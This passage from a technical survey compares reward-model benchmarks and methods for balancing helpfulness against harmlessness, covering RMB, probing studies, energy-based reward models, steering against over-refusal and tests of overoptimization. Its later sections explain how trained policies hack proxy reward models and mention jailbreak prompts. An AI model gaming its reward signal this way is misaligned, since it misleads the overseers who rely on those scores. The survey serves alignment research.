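Tests of larger reward models usually compare finished models, which differ in data, size and training method as well as goals. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, mostly from real users' conversations. Fourteen language models wrote the answers. GPT-4 listed five key features of a good response to each prompt and scored every answer against them, and the team used the scores to form more than 18,000 pairs of answers. Researchers have since used RMB to test energy-based reward models.

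RMB's harmlessness pairs can contain a refusal and a harmful answer, or two harmless answers, one better than the other. People found these pairs harder to judge than RewardBench's. On a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with RMB's harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time and with RewardBench's 89.1% of the time.

RMB also has a best-of-n test, in which a reward model gets a list right only if it scores one good answer above every worse answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged answers by written instructions, got 76% of the harmlessness pairs right but only 52% of the harmlessness lists.

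Zhou and colleagues ranked 19 reward models and concluded that it is hard for one model to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well. Among the top 10, they report that models ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness but was well behind GPT-4o on harmlessness. Among models that output a score directly, Eurus-RM-7B was best on helpfulness and Starling-RM-34B on harmlessness.

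This is weak evidence of a trade-off. With 10 models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing the top models also tends to create a negative correlation, because if two models have the same overall score, the one that does better on helpfulness must do worse on harmlessness. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, the two rankings have a positive correlation of about 0.67, because strong models tend to judge both goals better than weak ones.

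The correlation also depends on the kind of test. For the ten models with the highest overall scores, it is about −0.67 on the best-of-n lists and about +0.08 on the pairs. Some of the negative correlation may come from the safety training of general-purpose assistants. Zhou and colleagues note that these assistants sometimes gave a neutral verdict on harmful material instead of choosing an answer. A neutral verdict lowers a model's harmlessness score even if the model can tell which answer is worse.

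ArmoRM, which computes 19 scores internally, came eleventh overall. It got 66% of the harmlessness pairs right, compared with 76% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size that returns a single score. So a separate safety score doesn't guarantee better judgements about harm. The two models had different training data, however, so this comparison doesn't show which design is better.

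Harmlessness scores also varied more than helpfulness scores. The best models did well on non-violent crime and specialist advice but poorly on privacy and intellectual property. In scenarios about sex, some scored above 70% and others below chance. A single harmlessness score could hide these differences, just as an overall score hides the difference between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Harmlessness inside a scalar model

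A scalar reward model computes its score from a long vector that represents the whole prompt and answer. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested whether this vector contains separate information about harm. For their benchmark, MRMBench, they froze each reward model and trained a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input. They used about 12,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF to train the probe to label answers as harmful or harmless. They also trained probes for helpfulness and the other four HelpSteer attributes.

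On 1,000 test examples, the harmlessness probe was right 80% to 91% of the time for many of the reward models, so a developer could read out information about harm from these models with one extra linear layer. ArmoRM gets its safety score in much the same way.

UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B both scored only 54.5%, which suggests that their probes gave the same label to every answer. They had the highest helpfulness results in the main comparison, at 74.5% and 71.7%. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best model on harmlessness, scored 71.1% on helpfulness, so a representation can hold both kinds of information. Huo and colleagues found that no model ranked high on all six dimensions. They suggest that the training data may favour some dimensions or that current training methods may fail to balance them.

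The probes can miss information that is there. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on harmlessness was 67.3% with two labels but 79.3% in a harder version that split harmful answers into two levels. Merging those two levels afterwards could not lower the 79.3%, so the two-label probe should have been able to score at least that high on the same answers. High accuracy can also be misleading. On complexity, five models scored exactly 90.9%, which may just be the share of answers with the more common label.

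A vector can also contain information that does not affect the score. Suppose one entry records helpfulness, another records harm, and the reward equals the first entry. A probe would detect harm almost perfectly, but harm would not affect how the reward model ranks answers. RewardBench and RMB test the ranking, while MRMBench tests for information in the vector that a developer could add to the ranking.

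### From scoring well to training well

Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy with reinforcement learning, to check that their probes measure something useful. The policies' overall win rates correlated at 0.89 with the reward models' scores on MRMBench, 0.78 with those on RM-Bench and 0.34 with those on RewardBench. But the ten reward models came from only two language models and five amounts of data. More data probably improved both the probe results and the policies, so the correlation might be weaker among reward models that differ in other ways.

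Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check with best-of-n, using five answers to each prompt. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the quality of the chosen answers, and the correlation was generally stronger for its lists than for its pairs. RewardBench's rankings again correlated poorly. They didn't test reinforcement learning because they considered it too slow and unstable for this purpose.

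*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a reason for these weak correlations. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings do no damage in training and a few even help. For example, a mistake about two answers that the policy almost never writes can hardly affect what it learns. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that account for how much each mistake would damage training (its "harm-aware" accuracy has nothing to do with harmful content). In tests on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

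## Energy functions and reward distributions

Energy-based formulations do not capture the trade-off between helpfulness and harm any better than a reward does, because an energy is a score with its sign reversed. An energy function gives low values to desirable answers and high values to undesirable ones, and turns each value into a probability:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{-E(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $E(y)$ is the energy of answer $y$. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E(y)}$ over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Several groups report that energy-based methods improve results on harm or over-refusal, but those gains must come from the data, the training or the way the energy function is used.

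### Ordinary training already has an energy form

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Call the reweighted starting model $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the starting model and leaves

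$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is an energy-based model with energy $-r/\beta$ and base probabilities given by the starting model. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form follows from the objective and not from any particular training algorithm.

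Suppose the starting model gives the full sink answer 20% of the time and the partial answer 80% of the time. Their rewards are 3.0 and 1.0, and $\beta$ is 1. The full answer's weight is $0.2 \times e^3$, or about 4.02, and the partial answer's is $0.8 \times e^1$, or about 2.17. Dividing each weight by their total gives 65% for the full answer and 35% for the partial one. This policy scores 1.82 on the objective, compared with 1.40 for the starting model and 1.39 for a policy that always gives the full answer. The best policy gives the full answer 93% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 40% of the time when $\beta$ is 2.

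In energy terms, the two answers have energies of −3 and −1, and the other numbers in the example stay the same. Tan and Hong also prove results about models that repeatedly revise their own answers. They assume that the reward for moving from one answer to another is the difference between the two answers' values under a single quality function, which rules out preference cycles.

### Adding a helpfulness energy to a harm energy

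A developer with separate scores for helpfulness $h$ and harmlessness $s$ could give each its own energy, $-h/\beta$ and $-ws/\beta$, and add them. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{h(y)/\beta}\, e^{ws(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\, e^{(h(y)+ws(y))/\beta}$$

KL-penalised training on the weighted sum $h + ws$ targets exactly this policy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains that adding energies multiplies the corresponding distributions, and that each weight sharpens or flattens its own component. The product rule instead multiplies the two scores themselves.

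Energies can also express logical conditions. Suppose one energy is 0 for answers that are helpful enough and very large for all others, and a second does the same for harmlessness. Their sum is 0 only for answers that pass both tests, so it sets a minimum for each quality. Dai and Du give similar formulas for "or" and "not". A scalar reward that drops sharply below the same thresholds would also set these minimums.

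Dai and Du value these operations because they let people combine separately trained models without retraining them. For example, suppose two policies both started from the model above, one tuned for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, with $\beta$ at 1. The full answer scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harmlessness, while the partial answer scores 1.0 and 1.8. The helpful policy gives the full answer 65% of the time, and the harmless policy gives it 10% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling gives 17%, because the product includes the starting model's preference for the partial answer twice. Dividing once by the starting probabilities corrects this and gives 45%, the same as training on the sum of the two scores.

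Dai and Du note that energies from separately trained models have no common scale, so someone still has to choose the weights. Each energy must also be accurate wherever the combination puts most of its probability, and that region may contain few training examples for either goal. HH-RLHF, for example, contains few thoughtful replies to bad requests.

Sampling is also difficult, because nobody can sum $e^{-E}$ over every possible text. *ARM* (Pang, Xiong and Zhou, 2024) approximates sampling by drawing several answers from the starting model and picking one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, whereas best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring answer. ARM picks two answers per prompt this way, uses the reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer each, and trains the policy on those probabilities with a version of DPO.

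On Anthropic's dataset, ARM's policy won 77.7% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Best-of-n won 70.1%, DPO 67.3% and PPO 63.6%. Fine-tuning directly on answers sampled from the same energy-based target won 62.4%. ARM, PPO and direct fine-tuning all aim for this target, so its energy form cannot explain why ARM did better than the other two. Pang and colleagues used one scalar reward and one overall win rate, so their experiment provides no evidence about the trade-off between helpfulness and harm.

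### A distribution over one score

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, put the energy somewhere else. Their Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) corrects the scores of a finished scalar reward model, the base model. EBRM adds a small network that takes the base model's vector for the prompt and answer, called the embedding $e$, together with any candidate score $r$. It returns a number $f(e,r)$ that is high when the score suits the answer, so the energy is $-f$:

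$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{e^{f(e,r)}}{Z(e)}$$

The distribution here runs over possible scores for one answer, whereas the energies above defined distributions over answers.

Training the extra network requires no new labels. Lochab and Zhang ran the base model on its own training pairs and discarded the pairs it ranked the wrong way round, about 25%. They treated its scores for the remaining answers as roughly right. They added a little random noise to each score to make a positive example, then drew 768 negative examples from a much wider bell curve around the same score. The network learns to pick out the positive, with a correction for how likely each candidate was to be drawn. If the base model gave the full sink answer 1.4, for example, the positive might be 0.9 and the negatives might include −3.2, 2.5 and 6.0. After training on many similar answers, $f$ peaks near the scores that such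 answers usually receive.

To score a new answer, EBRM searches for that peak. It starts from the base model's score if that score is between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random point in that range. It then adjusts the score to raise $f$, for up to 50 steps. In the main experiment, the base model's scores had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31. If they followed a normal distribution, the search would start from a random point for about 40% of answers.

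One of the paper's examples is a request for a speech on why one gender is superior to the other. The base model gave 10.59 to a speech that complied and 7.10 to a refusal, while EBRM gave them 0.49 and 6.46. This correction concerns harm, but EBRM does not score harm separately. It models uncertainty about a single score and returns a single score, so it hides the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, as any scalar reward model does.

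The width of the distribution could still be informative. Lochab and Zhang measured an average variance of 3.14 on a set of easy chat pairs, 1.86 on refusals of offensive requests and 1.18 on misleading answers. They interpret a wide distribution as a sign of ambiguous human preferences. But the width does not show why they are ambiguous, and the filtering removes much of the evidence that raters disagree. If 60% of labels favour the full sink answer over the partial one and the base model agrees with that majority, the filter discards the other 40%.

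### What EBRM improved

The table gives accuracy (%) before and after adding EBRM to four base models. The first two columns come from RMB and the third from RewardBench.

| Base model | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 52.1 → 58.1 | 48.6 → 53.0 | 40.9 → 42.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 50.2 → 52.6 | 43.9 → 47.4 | 36.4 → 39.9 |
| 2.6 billion | 51.7 → 53.5 | 45.1 → 48.9 | 38.3 → 42.7 |
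| 8 billion | 72.4 → 72.4 | 76.4 → 77.0 | 92.6 → 92.7 |

The 6-point gain on harmlessness pairs that Lochab and Zhang emphasise comes from the smallest base model, which has 44 million parameters and is hardly better than guessing on RMB. On RewardBench's safety pairs it is worse than guessing, and reversing all its choices would give 59.1% accuracy, well above the 42.4% that EBRM achieved. The improvement on harmlessness pairs shrinks as the base model grows, and almost vanishes for the 8-billion-parameter model, a version of Skywork-Reward and the only one of the four that would be useful for training an assistant.

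Some of the gains for the three small models may come from blurring the scores, which would pull accuracy towards 50% from above or below, as ablation did in Tanwar and Atanasova's single-goal models. That pattern appears in three of RewardBench's four categories. The 44-million-parameter model fell from 81.0% to 78.2% on chat, rose from 31.0% to 35.5% on the harder chat pairs and rose slightly on safety, and both larger Pythia models moved in the same directions. Blurring cannot explain the gains on harmlessness pairs, where accuracy moved away from 50% at all three sizes, or the small gains on reasoning. Lochab and Zhang also used RewardBench to choose settings such as the spread of the negative examples, which may have raised EBRM's results on that benchmark.

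The competing methods were ensembles of three scalar reward models. One averaged the models' scores, another took the lowest, and the third subtracted a penalty for disagreement. The best of them got 53.5% on harmlessness pairs with the smallest models, compared with EBRM's 58.1%. EBRM was also faster than the ensemble, taking about 43 seconds to score the RewardBench test set compared with 65, though the base model alone took 22. None of these methods scored helpfulness and harm separately, so the experiment does not show whether modelling uncertainty about one score works better than using two scores.

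Lochab and Zhang also used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that had also supplied the preference labels for training. EBRM's policies reached higher gold-standard scores than the others, and reward hacking began later, though it eventually affected every method. With the strongest KL penalty, the gap between the methods narrowed. The gold standard gives a single score, so an improvement could come from helpfulness, harmlessness or both.

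### Scores that the comparisons leave open

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), which addresses a different weakness of preference training. Raters see only a few of the infinitely many possible answers to a prompt. Suppose they compare answers A and B many times but never see answer C. Their choices determine the gap between the scores of A and B, but any score for C gives the same Bradley–Terry loss.

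This matters for DPO, which treats the policy itself as a reward model. The implied reward of an answer is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If these implied rewards matched the true rewards up to a constant for each prompt, the policy would be the ideal $\pi^*$. But when the comparisons don't determine some scores, many policies minimise the DPO loss, and only one of them is $\pi^*$. Hong and colleagues found a sign of this after DPO training. Answers taken from unrelated prompts did not have substantially lower implied rewards than the rejected answers to the right prompt, although hardly anyone would prefer the unrelated answers.

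Their solution replaces the comparison of two answers with the probability that one answer beats all others:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

This is an energy-based model whose energy is minus the reward. Because its denominator covers every possible answer, its best fit is unique up to a constant for each prompt. Nobody can compute the full denominator, so the training loss uses a sample, contrasting the preferred answer with one or more rejected answers and with many mismatched ones, such as an answer about taxes in reply to the sink question. The mismatched answers take no extra work to collect. Hong and colleagues prove that the approximation error vanishes as the number of these negatives grows, and they report consistently better results than DPO on open benchmarks.

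EPA assumes one true reward, so it does not separate helpfulness from harm. An answer about taxes is a bad reply to the sink question because it is irrelevant, not dangerous. EPA might help with harm indirectly if a dangerous answer that raters never saw would otherwise get a high implied reward. But the policy probably learns little about such cases from the mismatched answers, because a plausible but dangerous answer looks nothing like an irrelevant one.

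### Steering away from both kinds of mistake

Energy Landscape Steering (ELS) addresses the trade-off more directly, with a single energy function that is high for both over-refusals and harmful compliance. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) apply it while the assistant is writing, without changing the language model's weights. The function takes hidden states as input, which are the vectors that the model's layers compute as it produces each token.

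To train it, Jiang and colleagues gave the language model 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts and sorted its hidden states by how it responded. States from helpful replies to harmless prompts and from refusals of harmful ones counted as good. States from refusals of harmless prompts and from compliance with harmful ones counted as bad. For a good state $h^+$ and bad states $h_i^-$, the loss is

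$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau}}{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{-E(h_i^-)/\tau}}$$

With a single bad state, this loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for a score of $-E/\tau$, so the energy function is a scalar reward model for hidden states.

The difference lies in how ELS uses the score. At each token, it moves the hidden state a small distance in the direction that lowers the energy most steeply:

$$h' = h - \eta \nabla E(h)$$

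The size of the step depends on $\eta$ and on how steep the energy is at that point, so the state hardly moves where the energy is nearly flat, as Jiang and colleagues expect it to be for ordinary requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, they made three steps per token in 15 of the model's layers.

The next table gives the percentage of prompts each model answered instead of refusing, before and after steering. The benign prompts come from the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse.

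| Model | Hard benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 82.6 | 10.7 → 9.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 78.4 | 1.6 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.5 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 → 80.6 | 28.3 → 23.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.1 → 84.8 | 20.1 → 18.9 |

Llama 3.1 refused far fewer harmless requests, while its compliance with harmful ones stayed about level, falling from 10.7% to 9.4%, or about seven prompts out of 512. Llama 2 complied with about five more harmful prompts, but its over-refusal dropped very sharply. The three Qwen models improved on both measures. Accuracy on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed.

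Earlier steering methods without an energy function also reduced over-refusal. One of them, AdaSteer, raised Llama 3.1's compliance with the hard benign prompts to 81.1%, almost as high as ELS did, but compliance with harmful prompts also rose, to 13.5%. The advantage of ELS over AdaSteer is therefore mostly its lower compliance with harmful prompts. Jiang and colleagues attribute the precision of ELS to its energy function, which separates good and bad states with a curved boundary, whereas earlier methods use a straight one. This is plausible, and a smaller energy network did worse (78.4% on the benign prompts), but any flexible classifier with a gradient could supply a curved boundary.

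The measurements have a serious weakness because they count a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Jiang and colleagues used this kind of matching both to label the training data and to score the results. A reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear about your sink" and then explains what to do would count as a refusal. A vague reply that avoids the listed phrases would count as compliance, so steering could raise the score by changing the wording of refusals. GPT-4o mini judged the responses in one of the safety tests, but the responses to benign prompts had no such check.

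Compliance is also a poor measure of helpfulness. The full, partial and careless sink answers would all count as good because each one answers a harmless question. Its labels treat refusal as right for every harmful request and answering as right for every harmless one, so ELS learns whether to answer but not how much risk an answer should carry. Explaining how to pick a lock would be as bad as explaining how to build a bomb if the dataset marked both requests as harmful.

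ELS therefore gives developers no way to set the trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The number of training examples of each mistake acts as a hidden weight, as it does in a mixed reward model. A separate energy function for each mistake would let developers adjust the weights during use, but Jiang and colleagues do not test this.

### When the spread comes from the raters

*Distributional Preference Learning*, the 2023 paper that introduced the term "hidden context", also replaces a single score with a distribution. Its method learns directly from the raters' choices, whereas EBRM learns from the scores of a model that has already averaged those choices.

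The four replies to the sink question show what averaging loses. Suppose half the raters judge helpfulness and half judge harmlessness, and each rater compares every pair and always picks the reply with the higher score on their goal. The table shows how many of the other three replies each one beats.

| Reply | Beaten on helpfulness | Beaten on harmlessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
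| Partial answer | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Careless answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When every pair has the same number of labels, a scalar reward model ranks the replies by their totals, which are their Borda counts. The totals also depend on which replies the developer included. Without the careless answer, the other three would tie with two wins each across the two goals, so the absurd refusal would get the same score as the full answer.

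The scalar model also fits these labels badly. The refusal wins half its comparisons with the full answer and half with the careless answer, which suggests that all three responses have the same score. But the full answer always beats the careless one, so no set of single scores can reproduce all these results.

One version of distributional preference learning gives each answer a normal distribution of scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is

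$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Lochab and Zhang call the same formula the Thurstone model, which is related to Bradley–Terry but older. Suppose the full answer has a mean reward of 2, the careless answer has a mean of −2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The full answer wins almost every time. If the refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, it beats the full answer 46% of the time and the careless answer 54% of the time. These rates are close to the actual results. The refusal's wide spread is a sign that raters are judging it by conflicting standards.

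The method does not detect every conflict. Labels comparing the full and partial answers also split evenly, because each answer is better on one goal. But both always beat the careless answer and tie with the refusal, so the model can fit the labels by giving both the same mean and a narrow spread. It therefore does not detect this conflict, which two separate scores would show.

A developer can use the distribution cautiously by ranking answers by a low quantile, the score an answer would exceed in most contexts. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, without indicating which goal each label concerned. The ordinary reward model sometimes scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak above a safe one. Ranking by a low quantile made this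 mistake less common, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

This result is more relevant to the trade-off than EBRM's because the disagreement came from two known goals, but it tested scoring, not a trained policy. Caution about uncertain scores also does not always mean caution about harm. In the sink example, the refusal has the widest spread of scores and so the worst low quantile, which is the right outcome. On a dangerous prompt, the same rule would penalise a justified refusal if helpfulness raters disliked it strongly enough.

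Later methods have mostly used distributions to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Lochab and Zhang describe several methods whose output layers estimate the uncertainty of a score, as well as Bayesian reward models and ensembles. A score can be uncertain because the model was trained on few similar answers, which more data would fix. But pooling more data won't make helpfulness and harmlessness raters agree. When a developer knows which goal each label concerns, training a separate score for each goal keeps that information. Distributional preference learning is more useful for overall verdicts, where nobody recorded how each rater weighed help against harm.

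## Tests of resistance to reward hacking

A reward model that ranks existing answers well can still fail when a policy trains against it, because training pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model overrates. Several scores might be harder to exploit than one, since an answer that one score overrates would also have to do well on the others. But this works only if the scores have different errors. If they all overrate long answers, a policy can raise them all by padding its answers.

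### A gold model in place of people

To detect reward hacking, researchers have to measure real quality throughout training, and asking people each time is expensive. The standard test, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaces people with a "gold" reward model, which labels pairs of answers to train a "proxy" reward model. Researchers then optimise against the proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and score the results with the gold model. In that OpenAI paper, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs, while the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

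As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for example, quality would peak at about 147 candidates per prompt. OpenAI's researchers chose the formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

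Random noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Average quality then rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score, and never falls. Averaging two such proxies with independent noise would raise this gain to two thirds of a point. The fall implies some other kind of error, such as rewarding a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. Averaging doesn't remove an error that both proxies share. If the gold model shares it too, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve.

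### A turning point for each score

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of test to a reward that combined several scores. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a line written by a person, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They evaluated the output with an average of other measures of text quality and diversity instead of a gold model.

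Training on either score alone first raised quality and then lowered it. The turning points, called proxy points, shifted when both scores were considered together, because the scores were correlated. A fixed weighted sum can therefore push one score past its turning point while the other still has room to improve, so that no single stopping time suits both.

In their most successful method, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while each score matches its proxy point. Training continually adjusts the weight on each score, and a weight can become negative to bring an excessive score back down. Proxy points mark where a score stops being a reliable guide, unlike the limits in *Safe RLHF*, which mark how much harm a developer will accept.

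This method beat the best fixed weights from ten trial runs and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. However, finding the targets required the independent quality measure, which a developer may not have. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It used a gold model to find the turning point over several runs and chose the most conservative result.

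### SMORM: two outputs on one backbone

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether attribute ratings make an ordinary preference score harder to exploit. Their reward model, SMORM, has two outputs on one backbone. The first is an overall score learned from preference pairs, and the second is a set of attribute scores learned from ratings. With $f(x,y)$ for the backbone's representation of a prompt and answer, the loss is

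$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r))\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is the preferred answer in a pair, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of ratings. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over preference pairs, and the second is the squared error, averaged over rated answers. Both terms train the backbone, whereas ArmoRM keeps its backbone frozen. After training, a developer can use the overall score alone (SMORM-F), the mean of the attribute scores (SMORM-L) or the average of the two (SMORM-M).

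In the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork80K dataset and took the policy's prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback. The attribute ratings came from HelpSteer2, but only for answers that were also in Skywork80K, so SMORM's training data included extra ratings but no extra answers. The reward models and the policy all started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the gold model had 7 billion parameters. The team ran PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n with up to 405 candidates.

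SMORM-F and SMORM-M did better than every competing method in both the best-of-$n$ and PPO tests. GRM, a reward model whose training also includes text generation, improved the gold score under PPO, but its gold scores fell as $n$ grew in the best-of-$n$ test. ODIN, which separates quality from length, improved modestly under best-of-$n$ but got worse under PPO, so separating out one known bias was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

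Zhang and colleagues also trained a scalar model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. The gold score rose steadily under PPO, but under best-of-n the average did worse than the scalar model alone, which they attribute to the weakness of the attribute model. The noise example shows how an extra score can make a reward less reliable. If the second proxy's noise has nine times the variance of the first's, a one-point rise in their average brings only 0.29 points of quality, compared with 0.5 for the first proxy alone. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which concerns image generation, similarly hypothesises that weak reward models are easier to hack.

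SMORM-F performed about as well as SMORM-M, even though its policy trained on only one score. The attribute ratings evidently helped by improving the backbone, not by adding scores to the policy's training objective. This is evidence for training a reward model on several kinds of judgement, but not for combining several scores afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute output to examine what the policies had learned. With an ordinary scalar reward, scores for complexity and verbosity rose while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM-F, all five rose. But the attribute output shares its backbone with the SMORM-F reward, so an error in that backbone could raise both the reward and the attribute scores. GPT-4o, an outside judge, also compared the policies on 500 prompts. With reward models trained on 40,000 preference pairs, the SMORM-F policy beat the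 scalar model's policy 75.7% of the time and lost 23.8%.

The benefit may depend on the size of the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, neither the scalar model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still achieved higher gold scores than GRM.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues explain SMORM-F's success with a theorem about its two outputs. If $r_s$ is the overall score and $r_m$ is the mean attribute score, then for every answer

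$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

A higher overall score thus guarantees a higher minimum for the mean attribute score. With $c$ at 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.4, an answer with an overall score of 2 must have a mean of at least 0.6, and an answer with a score of 3 must have a mean of at least 1.1. The answer that scores 3 could still have the lower mean, because only the minimum rises. If $\varepsilon$ is large, the minimum may be too low to matter.

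The proof assumes that the attributes, taken together, do not fall as the overall score rises, and $c$ is positive only if they rise. This assumption is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where correctness and helpfulness are almost the same measurement. But helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models for the two goals made opposite choices on many refusal tests.

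The theorem can hold during such a conflict and still give no protection against harm. Suppose each extra point of overall score tends to raise helpfulness by 0.8 and lower harmlessness by 0.3. The two changes add up to 0.5, so $c$ is 0.25 and the guaranteed mean rises while harmlessness falls. If harmlessness fell by 0.8 instead, $c$ would be zero and a higher overall score would not raise the guaranteed mean.

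A second theorem states that joint training makes both outputs more accurate, because each kind of label provides information about the shared backbone. The theorem assumes that the backbone is large enough to fit both kinds of label without systematic error, which might not be true of a small network trained on conflicting goals.

### Better scores from the same backbone

Joint training also improved accuracy on fixed answers. The table compares an ordinary scalar model with SMORM-F on RewardBench (%).

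| Backbone and number of preference pairs | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 66.2 → 81.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 → 72.8 | 73.8 → 78.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 64.9 → 80.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 → 79.8 | 86.7 → 85.9 |

Safety accuracy rose by about 15 points in the runs with 40,000 pairs, which used HelpSteer2 ratings. HelpSteer2 has no harm rating, but sensible refusals may get high helpfulness ratings. The gain was smaller for Gemma and disappeared for Mistral with 400,000 pairs, but those runs used ratings from GPT models, so the number of pairs may not explain the difference.

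The attribute output improved more. For Mistral with 40,000 pairs, its RewardBench score rose from 66.0 when trained alone to 79.9 when trained jointly. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the equal weights with a gate like ArmoRM's, and the score reached 89.0. Because a 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8, they claim that a 7-billion-parameter model can outperform one of that size.

The smaller model leads by only 0.2 points, and the larger model scored higher on safety (92.8 to 91.6). Both models used HelpSteer2, but the smaller one and its gate also learned from 40,000 preference pairs. The result shows that plentiful preference pairs can make up for scarce ratings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having two outputs.

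### An easy reward can take over

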